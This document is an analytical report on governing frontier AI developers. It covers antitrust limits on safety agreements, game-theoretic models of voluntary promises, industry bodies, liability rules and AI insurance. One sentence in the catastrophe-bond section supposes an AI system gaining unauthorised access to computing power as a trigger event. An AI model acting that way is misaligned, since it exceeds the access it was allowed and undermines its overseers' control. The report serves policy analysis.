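Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit technical development. An agreement can be exempt if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place.

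A shared testing standard could meet these conditions more easily than a common limit on development speed, especially if any company could help write it and use it. A speed limit might prevent accidents, but the developers would have to show that no milder measure would be enough. Under European Commission guidelines from 2023, benefits to society as a whole count only if the people who receive them largely overlap with the product's consumers. A safer model mainly protects people who never bought it, so some of its benefit might not count.

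The European Commission's case against German carmakers shows that a technical agreement can break competition law without fixing prices if the companies agree not to develop better technology. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss systems that clean diesel exhaust. They agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid and avoided competing to clean the exhaust better than the law required. In 2021, the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total, while Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. AI developers that agreed on a minimum level of safety could similarly turn it into a maximum if they also agreed not to compete to exceed it.

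### When a promise holds without a contract

Competitors sometimes cooperate without an enforceable contract because they expect to deal with one another again. Suppose the three developers face the same choice about the precaution in every period. They promise to take it, and to stop taking it permanently if any of them breaks the promise.

A developer that keeps its promise gets 18 in each period. One that cheats gets 20 until the others notice, and nothing after that. Let k be the number of periods before they notice, and δ the weight a developer places on the next period compared with the current one. If δ is 0.9, a gain of 100 one period from now is worth 90 today. The value of keeping the promise forever is 18/(1 − δ), and the value of cheating is 20(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good if

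δ^k ≥ 0.1

With a δ of 0.9, the promise holds even if cheating stays hidden for 21 periods, but with a δ of 0.5, it holds only if cheating stays hidden for at most three. The weight δ is lower if managers are impatient or the company may not survive to the next period.

The threshold is this low only because cheating raises a developer's payoff so little, from 18 to 20. With n developers, a cost c and a benefit b to each, the threshold is (c − b)/((n − 1)b). If the precaution costs 25, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.75. At that cost and with a δ of 0.9, the others have to notice cheating within two periods instead of 21.

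The threat to stop for good may also be hard to believe. After one developer has cheated, the other two could still gain 8 each by keeping the promise between themselves. If they did, the cheater would go on collecting 20 every period, so cheating would have left it better off. The threat works only if the other two are willing to give up that 8 each.

A promise is much weaker if one developer's win ends the competition, because the others have no later period in which to punish the winner. Suppose δ is 0.9 and a developer that cheats now wins a final prize of 600 in the next period. Cheating is worth 20 + 0.9 × 600 = 560. Keeping the promise forever is worth 180, and even if a one-in-three chance of the prize adds 200, the total is 380. Noticing the cheating sooner would help only if the others could still stop the cheater from winning.

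The promise can fail earlier if everyone knows when the race will end. In the last period, nobody has anything to lose by cheating, so everybody cheats. Good behaviour in the second-to-last period therefore earns no reward, so everybody cheats in that period too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a race with no finish line, in which companies might compete indefinitely to stay ahead. That would give them more reason to keep their promises. But the work they cite on such races finds that one company tends to gain a lasting lead. The others then have little with which to threaten it, although a leader that feels secure has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

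They list five conditions that make cooperation easier. Three appear in the formula: a large gain if everyone cooperates, a small advantage from cheating, and a heavy loss if nobody cooperates. The other two, trust and a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, matter more for getting cooperation started. In the example, a developer that takes the precaution alone ends with −2, so it risks little by going first, but in a real race a developer that slowed down alone could lose its lead.

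### Promises to assist, pause or slow down

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. If every developer had made and kept this promise, a company that had fallen behind would have had no reason to cut corners to catch up.

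But OpenAI would itself decide whether a rival was close enough and careful enough to trigger the promise. It would also have to keep the promise near the end of the race, when the prize is close and a company has little future cooperation to lose by breaking its word. A payment could make the promise more credible. Suppose a company in second place has a 10% chance of winning a prize of 600. It would want at least 60 to give up that chance, and the leader would pay up to 60 for it, plus whatever the reduced danger is worth to the leader. Both could gain if ending the race made their models safer, but competition law normally prohibits paying a competitor to leave the market.

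Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. It removed that pledge in February 2026. In the example, an unconditional pledge gives rivals the benefit of the precaution without giving them a reason to take it themselves. A promise to pause if others do the same could support a lasting deal, because a rival that broke the deal would lose the benefit of the company's pause. But if the company alone judges whether the others have done enough, it can use the condition as an excuse not to pause.

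In a September essay, Amodei tried to get several companies to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported his call. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the warnings irresponsible and unscientific. Nvidia sells chips to the developers and could lose sales in a slowdown. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel". The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he accepted the need for safety rules but objected to who would write them.

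The other companies gave up little by supporting the essay. The first of Amodei's three steps, admitting outside evaluators, requires no coordination with competitors. The second, common limits within democratic countries, raises all the difficulties of the contract, and the third would extend coordination to governments such as China's. The companies' public support is therefore weak evidence that any of them would accept a limit that reduced its own lead.

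BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that a broader group of six governments and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" in November. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

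A public promise can have some legal force even without a contract. The White House Accord contains no penalties, but the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that publicly make such commitments and then break them. This works better for a specific promise, such as hiring an outside auditor, than for a general one to act responsibly, and it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

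### How nuclear operators inspect one another

An industry body can make its members' promises more like contracts by checking what the members do. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, visit each plant about every two years, compare the work they see with the institute's standards and rate the plant. The institute keeps the ratings confidential but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so a low rating embarrasses the plant's owner in front of the people best able to judge it.

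Insurance adds a financial penalty. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries* explains that US regulators require at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each reactor site for stabilising the reactor and cleaning up after an accident. They introduced this requirement because they feared an operator might be unable to pay for the work. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the operators, covers every licensed site. It requires its members to belong to the institute and uses the institute's findings when setting premiums.

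This arrangement reduces several of the obstacles to a contract. The inspectors know the work well enough to judge actions that a court could not, and the institute can revise its standards after each new kind of incident. The operators also pay for one another's accidents. If 50 equal owners of a mutual insurer had to cover a claim of 1 billion, each would pay 20 million. Each operator therefore has a reason to want the others inspected strictly. An operator that left would have to find the compulsory insurance elsewhere.

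The institute's influence also depends on the regulator. For years, its inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but pressure from other operators did not get the owner to fix the problems they found. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the company's directors that its management was failing, and the top executives soon left.

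In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) drew lessons for AI companies from nuclear power and aviation, and concluded that voluntary bodies can do important safety work. But they chose two industries in which such bodies had been central to improving safety, and both have strong regulators. Their examples show that self-regulation can work under those conditions, but are weaker evidence of how often it works without them.

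### How Responsible Care improved a reputation

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after the Bhopal disaster. Members of its main trade association had to adopt the programme's principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution, accidents and transport. At first, the programme did not require outside inspections, and members that fell short faced little risk of a penalty.

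*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, and found that members improved more slowly. The companies that joined also tended to be dirtier already, so the programme may have attracted those that most needed a better reputation. Because companies chose whether to join, it is hard to prove that membership itself slowed improvement. But the result does not support the claim that the codes made members cleaner than they would otherwise have been.

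Barnett and King (2008) found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company hurt other companies' share prices less after the Responsible Care programme began. By this measure, the programme gave companies some protection from the reputational damage of one another's accidents.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Investors may have believed that the programme made plants safer or would help the industry avoid stricter laws, and either belief could protect share prices without any reduction in emissions. The programme may also have prevented accidents without affecting routine pollution, a benefit that King and Lenox's comparison would not show.

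A better reputation benefits companies as a group, but it benefits society only if they deserve it. In the hospital example, suppose 80% of developers are careless, and an industry body gives every member the same safety label without checking. If the label persuades the hospital to grant wide access, a careless developer gains business while the hospital gets 1 instead of 4. The trade association later required members to have outsiders certify their management systems, which can make a label more informative about the company that carries it.

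### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. It publishes guidance on safety practices and helps members share information about threats and flaws. In March 2025, it announced that its members had agreed on a way to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

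| Industry body | Inspection of members | Sanctions | Regulator behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Regular plant visits | Pressure from other operators, insurance costs | Can shut down a plant |
| Responsible Care in its early years | No outside inspection required | Little used | Enforced environmental law, but not the codes |
| Frontier Model Forum | No regular inspections | No fines | No federal licensing of frontier models |

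The Forum therefore resembles early Responsible Care more than the nuclear institute. It can still help when members already want to cooperate, for example when one wants to warn the others about a new kind of attack. A trusted channel makes the warning easier to give and reduces the legal risk. But the Forum has little power over a member that would rather skip an expensive precaution.

A body that can only expel its members cannot enforce a rule that costs them more than membership is worth. Suppose membership brings a developer 5 a year in useful information and a better reputation. The precaution costs the developer 2 a year more than the developer gains from it, so the developer will accept a rule requiring it, but would leave over a rule with a net cost of 15. Membership is worth far more to nuclear operators because their insurance depends on it.

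The comparison also leaves out differences between the industries. Nuclear inspectors visit plants whose basic design is known and changes slowly, while AI inspectors would have to keep up with models that change every few months. Nuclear operators mostly sell electricity in separate areas, so they lose little by showing one another how they work. AI developers compete with one another, so their inspectors could not simply be staff borrowed from other developers.

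### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a stronger body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from Hassabis, who proposed in July that an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, test the most powerful models before release. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

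Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. FINRA examines its members and can fine them or bar them from the industry. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. An AI authority without government oversight would lack the compulsory membership and supervision that make FINRA's penalties hard to escape. The companies had not said how the new authority would enforce its standards.

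According to Li Jia's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, which relays an article in The Information, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also run its own tests. Accreditation could help even without fines, because customers and officials could ignore audits by unqualified firms.

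Membership was undecided too, and the planners did not expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models at first. Leaving them out would make agreement easier, since three companies can settle on a standard faster than ten. But it would also leave part of the danger uncovered, and some people in the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to competitors that had not helped write its rules.

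An open standard with published reasons would partly answer that objection. Seats for outsiders could also help, particularly if the founding companies could not outvote them on who counts as a frontier developer. But voting rights alone would not make members follow the rules. For that, leaving would have to mean losing something developers need, such as insurance, large customers or legal permission to operate.

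## Liability and insurance

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. A court can impose it on a developer that has no contract with the people harmed, whereas an industry body can bind only its members. A developer that expects to pay for the damage its models do has a reason to prevent it, so liability works much like a price on harm. A developer can also buy liability insurance. The insurer charges a premium to cover some of the damages, and it may require precautions before it agrees to provide cover.

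### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for the harm it causes only if it took less than reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay no matter how careful it was. American courts apply negligence to most accidents and strict liability to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives.

Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. A precaution costs $0.3 billion and halves the chance, which reduces the expected harm by $0.5 billion. If the developer has enough money to pay any damages, it takes the precaution under either negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, it spends $0.3 billion and owes nothing after an accident, instead of expecting to pay $1 billion. Under strict liability, the precaution lowers its total expected cost from $1 billion to $0.8 billion.

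Negligence and strict liability can also lead the developer to different decisions about whether to run the model at all. Suppose the model earns the developer 0.6 billion and benefits nobody else. Even with the precaution, it costs society 0.8 billion, so it isn't worth running. Under negligence, the developer runs it anyway, because it keeps 0.3 billion after paying for the precaution and the victims bear the remaining risk. Under strict liability, the developer would bear that risk too and lose 0.2 billion, so it doesn't run the model.

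Negligence also requires a court to decide what reasonable care was. Courts often compare a company's conduct with the usual practice in its industry, which is a weak test if the whole industry is careless. Strict liability avoids the question of reasonable care, but a victim must still prove that the model caused the harm.

### When the developer cannot pay

Steven Shavell's "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986) analysed how companies behave when they cannot pay the full damages. Suppose the developer in the example has assets of only 20 billion. Under strict liability, its expected payment is 1% of that, or 0.2 billion. The precaution costs 0.3 billion and would still save society 0.5 billion, but it would save the developer only 0.1 billion, so the developer doesn't buy it.

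Negligence does somewhat better because a careful developer is not liable. The precaution then saves the developer 0.2 billion, which is still too little to justify buying it. The developer would buy it only with assets of at least 30 billion under negligence, or at least 60 billion under strict liability.

Such a developer has little reason to buy insurance either. Cover for the full 100 billion would cost at least 1 billion a year but save the developer only 0.2 billion. The rest of the cover would benefit only the victims, which is the main argument for compulsory insurance.

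Bankruptcy also costs a company's owners its future profits, which can make them more careful. If those profits are worth more than another 40 billion, the developer buys the precaution even under strict liability. But Trout describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which the fear of bankruptcy can reduce care. In that model, a company that is more likely to fail commercially than because of an accident saves its money for staying in business. Trout thinks this fits AI start-ups that lose money and depend on investors.

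### Why rivals usually cannot sue

Liability also leaves out most of the harm that one developer's accident does to other developers, such as lost customers and the cost of complying with new rules. Lawyers call these losses purely economic because they don't follow from an injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property.

American courts generally reject claims for purely financial losses when the harm was unintentional. In 2015, a leak from a gas storage site near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes for months, and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the businesses could not recover these losses from the gas company. Courts make some exceptions, such as when the two sides had a special relationship.

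Congress can change the rule for particular industries. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 lets businesses claim profits they lost because of an oil spill, even if the oil didn't touch their property. After BP's 2010 spill, the government temporarily stopped deepwater drilling. But a federal judge in Louisiana later rejected claims by companies that lost business because of the stoppage. An AI developer that had to suspend its work because of a rival's accident would be in a similar position.

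European countries differ in how they treat purely economic loss. Germany's main rule on accidental harm protects life, health, property and similar rights, but not wealth as such. In England, a factory can claim for goods ruined when a careless contractor cuts off its power, but not for the further goods it could have made. French law has no general bar on claiming for such loss, but the loss must be certain and a direct result of the fault. A developer that lost customers because they stopped trusting AI would find this hard to prove.

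Suppose an accident has a 10% chance of doing 10 billion of damage to outsiders and costing four rivals 5 billion each, and the developer is liable only for the damage to outsiders. The developer expects to pay 1 billion in damages, while the expected loss to outsiders and rivals together is 3 billion. If preventing the accident costs 2 billion, the developer doesn't prevent it, even if it can pay every claim in full.

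Letting the rivals sue would not always be better for society, because some of their losses are not losses to society. Courts also worry that one mistake could lead to unlimited claims. A company has a much better case if a rival's AI system damaged its computers or data, as in the Hugging Face breach, than if it only lost customers.

Liability doesn't reward developers for benefiting others. If one developer's safety method prevents accidents at other companies, liability law doesn't make those companies pay for it. A post published by the Institute for Law & AI argues that liability suits the risks that developers impose on outsiders but cannot by itself solve the public-good problem of safety research.

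### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts can only collect what a developer is able to pay. In "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil therefore proposed that when a smaller accident could easily have become a catastrophe too large to compensate, courts add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to reflect that risk. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same argument with the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt its developer, which would then have no financial reason to care whether the harm was even greater.

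In the earlier example, the developer cannot pay 80 billion of the possible 100 billion in damages. At a 1% probability, the expected shortfall is 0.8 billion. If similar near misses have a 10% probability, punitive damages of 8 billion for each would add the missing 0.8 billion to the developer's expected payments. If the precaution also halves the chance of a near miss, it saves the developer 0.1 billion in expected damages for the harm itself and 0.4 billion in expected punitive damages. The total of 0.5 billion equals the saving to society, so the developer buys the precaution.

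Punitive damages for near misses work only if near misses are frequent enough. If their probability is below 4%, the damages would have to exceed 20 billion, which is more than the developer could pay. Some catastrophes might give no warning at all. A developer could also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely, and damages of 8 billion would give it a strong incentive to hide any near miss that occurred.

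American law is another obstacle, because courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. The US Supreme Court has also said that these damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and that a jury may not use them to punish harm to people outside the lawsuit. An award based mainly on a catastrophe that didn't happen would be hard to reconcile with these limits, so legislation or a change in the case law would probably be needed first.

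### Making developers pay for one another

Benjamin Gil Friedman's "Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms" (2025) proposes that when the developer at fault cannot pay for all the harm it caused, the other developers jointly cover the rest. If five developers have assets of 20 billion each and one of them does 100 billion of harm, it pays its 20 billion and the other four pay 20 billion each.

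The precaution now saves each of the five developers 0.1 billion, so as a group they gain 0.5 billion for a cost of 0.3 billion. But the careless developer, which has to take the precaution, still saves only 0.1 billion, less than the precaution costs. The others therefore have to pay it or put pressure on it. If each of the other four gave it 0.06 billion, all five would gain.

Shared liability therefore gives rivals a financial reason to watch one another, but they still have to see what the others are doing and agree on what to demand. Trout doubts that liability after an accident is enough to make them do this. In this example, a single accident would also bankrupt four careful companies, and customers could lose every frontier model at once.

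### How American nuclear operators share liability

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 already makes companies share the cost of a rival's accident. Operators of large American nuclear reactors have to carry liability insurance, and since a change in 1975 they also have to contribute after a serious accident at anyone's plant. The amounts have applied since the start of 2024:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
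|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Shared layer | All operators, after the accident | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or almost $16 billion in total |
| Above both layers | Nobody automatically; Congress decides what to do | No fixed amount |

The operators would pay their share of the second layer in instalments of up to about $25 million per reactor a year. The Act also channels claims to the operator's insurance, so victims don't have to work out whether the operator, the builder or a supplier was at fault. In return, the Act caps the operators' liability at roughly $16 billion. In March 2024, Congress extended the system to the end of 2065.

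The shared layer has never had to pay. After Three Mile Island, insurers in the primary layer paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Operators had been liable for one another's accidents for four years before the accident, but they founded their inspection institute and their own insurer only after it. Trout takes this as evidence that a possible future bill changes behaviour less than an annual premium.

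Raising $16 billion from five AI developers would require $3.2 billion from each. The largest could afford that, but the $16 billion would cover less than a sixth of the harm in the $100 billion example. Capping an operator's liability also removes its financial reason to prevent damage above the cap.

### Liability law for frontier developers in late 2026

As of late 2026, no American statute makes frontier developers strictly liable for a catastrophe or requires them to insure against one. Victims rely on state law about negligence and defective products, which courts have begun to apply to chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over a teenager's suicide proceed against Character.AI. OpenAI faces a lawsuit from the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

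Since January 2026, a slight change in California law has prevented defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that the state's main law on frontier AI requires companies to report risks and safeguards but doesn't focus on liability. It limits financial penalties to $1 million per violation. An earlier bill would have imposed liability on some AI companies, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on fines that the state collects. Fines of this size matter little to a company with revenue in the billions.

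The European Union's new directive on defective products expressly includes software and AI. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and victims don't have to prove negligence. But only individuals can claim under it, which excludes rival developers, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or lost or corrupted private data. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help victims of AI prove their claims, but withdrew it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that the European Parliament chose not to challenge the withdrawal.

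### Why insurers avoid the largest risks

Insurers normally set premiums from records of past losses. Car crashes are frequent enough for insurers to estimate which drivers will cost them more, but no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, and insurers may learn little about the next model from the records of older ones.

AI losses can also hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing 10 million in a year. It expects claims of 100 million a year. If the losses are unrelated, claims exceed 200 million in fewer than one year in 500. But if all 1,000 companies use the same AI model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and 10 billion in the other, so it has to keep 10 billion available. If investors want an extra 5% a year for tying up this money, the insurer has to collect 600 million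 a year in premiums instead of 100 million.

Moral hazard is another obstacle because insurers cannot easily observe how a developer trains and protects its models. Developers that know they are careless will also be the most eager to buy insurance.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not exceed their capacity. Larger losses, such as those from the collapse of critical infrastructure, would be nearly impossible to insure. Trout likewise puts the limit for one company at about $20 billion. He adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure and warlike acts, and that they cap each claim far below the size of these losses.

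### The exclusions of 2026

Many ordinary business policies don't mention AI, and insurers and customers have generally assumed that they cover it. Insurers are now trying to exclude it. Verisk, which writes standard wording that many American insurers use, has issued optional exclusions for generative AI. In April 2026, The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests by subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

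More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. One reason is the growth in lawsuits about generative AI, whose cumulative number in the United States rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. CSIS also cites an assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, which found that generative AI clearly failed three of nine standard conditions for insurability: the largest possible loss is too big, the frequency of losses is unknown, and the customer knows much more than the insurer.

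A few insurers cover AI. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has tested itself, and Beazley asks customers how they govern their use of AI. But CSIS reports that these specialised policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total. Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors from its own funds.

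CSIS argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of AI in the United States, and that they are regulating it by withdrawing cover. Many businesses won't do what they can't insure. Insurers could instead cover companies that follow good practices, as fire insurers did when they founded the body that writes American fire codes.

This worry is mainly about the businesses that use AI. Insurers also don't have to use an approved exclusion, and competition may keep some from doing so. If they do use it, the effect on developers depends on the developers' contracts. CSIS notes that AI companies limit what they owe their business customers, so those customers, or the people they serve, bear much of the loss. Some businesses might then stop using AI, and the lost sales would give the developer a reason to make its model safer for them, but not to prevent harm to people who are customers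 of neither the developer nor those businesses.

CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents, talks between federal and state officials before the exclusions become standard, and licensed organisations to verify companies' safety practices. It also wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop, modelled on Price-Anderson, for losses that private insurers can't absorb. A backstop would help victims, but if developers paid too little for it, taxpayers would subsidise the risk. Trout reports that the federal backstop for terrorism insurance collects nothing in advance, and that there is evidence it made insurers less careful than similar programmes did elsewhere.

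### Trout's test of when insurance lowers harm

Trout tries to explain why insurance sometimes reduces accidents and sometimes increases them. In his account, if companies already take the right amount of care without insurance, insuring them can only make things worse, because it weakens their reason to be careful. Insurance lowers harm only if companies take too little care for a reason that an insurer can correct, and if the insurer's efforts reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it.

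Trout finds several such reasons among frontier developers, including the race for customers, the spillovers from safety research and the industry's shared reputation. He adds that people often treat very small probabilities as zero, and that founders of start-ups tend to be overconfident. The developer that moves fastest may also be the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurers, by contrast, study rare disasters for a living, and European regulators require them to hold enough money to survive all but about one year in 200.

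Whether an insurer then reduces the danger depends on several conditions:

- The insurer works harder when a few large policies expose it to big losses. Trout cites studies in which insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes increased harm, while insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, reduced it.
- A mutual tends to prevent more losses than an insurer with outside shareholders, because its customers own it and keep the savings.
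- An insurer with no competitors keeps more of the benefit of its safety research. If several insurers compete, one can pay for the research and another can then offer the safer customer a lower premium.
- Strict liability leaves less room for legal manoeuvres. Under negligence, a single insurer for the whole industry might even resist better safety practices, because a higher standard of care would make more of its customers liable.

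Trout concluded that inability to pay is not the main reason for carelessness, contrary to what he had expected and previously argued. He asked whether each developer could pay an additional $20 billion, the most that insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise money from investors. These judgments rest on figures from mid-2025, when OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, put it at $852 billion in March 2026. But a high valuation doesn't mean a company has the cash to pay, and the valuation could collapse after an accident.

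This conclusion depends heavily on the $20 billion limit. A developer that can pay $20 billion may still be unable to pay $100 billion or more, so inability to pay could remain a serious problem for the largest disasters. Trout's calculation mainly shows that private insurance can't solve this problem. If the developer in the first example bought another $20 billion of cover, it and its insurer would together have $40 billion at stake. The precaution would save them $0.2 billion, still less than its cost of $0.3 billion.

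Trout also thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He infers that competition and beliefs about the technology matter more. This is a guess about two people, and it doesn't measure how much each cause contributes.

### A compulsory mutual

Trout opposes requiring every AI company to buy modest cover, because insurers would exclude catastrophes, spend little effort on each customer and learn about the risk from claims as they came in. The largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries known as captives.

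Trout proposes requiring each of the few companies at the frontier to insure against specified catastrophes for perhaps $2 billion or more. They could not use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, and the policies could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit, but he expects the market to fail well before $2 billion. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they didn't, it would require insurance companies to cover them jointly, probably at higher prices.

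The mutual could borrow engineers from its members, pay for shared safety research and set minimum standards. It would resemble the developers' contract from the earlier example, except that the law would require every developer to remain a member.

A premium discount alone would change little. In the first example, the precaution lowers the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point. That reduction is worth $10 million a year to an insurer with $2 billion at stake, but the precaution costs $300 million. An ordinary insurer would therefore neither pay for the precaution nor insist on it. A mutual owned by developers has more reason to insist, because its owners would also lose customers and face new rules after an accident. But it too would ignore public harm that courts don't make its members pay for. Five owners with similar models also spread the risk poorly, since the same flaw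 could affect them all.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from wider use of AI insurance. He says the company didn't fund the research, and he favours a mutual insurer that might compete with it. He argues mostly from theory and from other industries, and he doesn't estimate how much harm the requirement would prevent.

An insurance requirement also depends on liability. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a draft report about frontier AI for California, makes this its first point. The Institute for Law & AI published the comments, which express only their authors' views. The paper agrees that insurance could improve the measurement of risk and help compensate victims, but objects to the idea that insurance could make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause without liability.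 If nobody can sue a developer for some kind of harm, the developer's liability insurer won't have to pay for that harm and so has no reason to prevent it.

### What cyber insurance suggests

Law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy professor Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would make AI much safer. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they draw on the history of insurance against cyberattacks. By Trout's account of their work, insurers in that market struggled to judge the risk of individual companies and relied on obvious features such as size and industry. A company that improves its security in a way the insurer can't see gets no discount.

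Cyber insurers have sometimes reduced what their customers owe without reducing the harm. After a breach, they often provide lawyers, who try to keep damaging findings out of court. This can save the insurer money, but other companies then learn less about how to prevent the next attack. If AI insurers did the same, incident reports would become even scarcer.

Trout answers that insurers can refuse cover to customers without basic protections. Cyber insurers came to require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and according to Tech Policy Press, insurers' worries made such measures standard. Trout adds that even crude premiums based on a company's size reduce risky activity by making it more expensive.

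He also points out that cyber insurance has mostly been profitable. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims on American cyber policies that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. But insurers can profit by excluding the worst losses, so this is weak evidence that their customers became more secure. CSIS credits insurers with setting the practical standards for corporate cybersecurity, but says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify what customers did. AI insurers with similar questionnaires would probably get customers to take some basic precautions, but would be unlikely to find a dangerous flaw in an unreleased model. A mutual with its own inspectors might do better if its members gave them access.

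### Catastrophe bonds

Developers could also transfer some of the risk to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, like those that already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined AI disaster happens, the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose some or all of it. Because the money is set aside in advance, victims don't have to rely on an insurer being able to pay.

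The proposal assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want an annual return of 10% to 14%, because the risk is new and hard to estimate. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support bonds of about $350 million to $500 million. The hope is that the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

Even $5 billion would cover only 5% of a $100 billion loss. The proposal's main purpose, however, is to encourage safety. An independent index would rate each developer, and the safer ones would pay less. But if the yearly payment is $10 million, a 50% discount saves only $5 million, which could pay for some paperwork or a modest test but not a major precaution. A poor rating might matter more through its effect on customers and regulators.

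The event that makes investors pay would also be hard to define. Basing payment on court-awarded damages is accurate but can take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of computing power, allows quick payment but may happen without causing harm, or not happen in a real disaster. A bond could instead pay when AI losses across the whole industry pass a set level. Nobody would then have to establish which developer was at fault, but each developer would bear less of the cost of its own carelessness.

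Hurricanes rarely move the stock market, so investors use ordinary catastrophe bonds to diversify. An AI disaster would probably make AI shares fall just as bonds covering such disasters lost value. Investors who own many AI shares would therefore want a higher return on these bonds, although others could protect themselves by betting against the shares.

AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the danger is greater than developers or regulators assume. It could also mean that investors didn't understand the trigger or didn't trust the index. If the bonds did sell, but investors demanded, say, a 14% return, outsiders couldn't tell how much of that reflected the danger and how much reflected investors' uncertainty about it.

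## Taxes, subsidies and common rules

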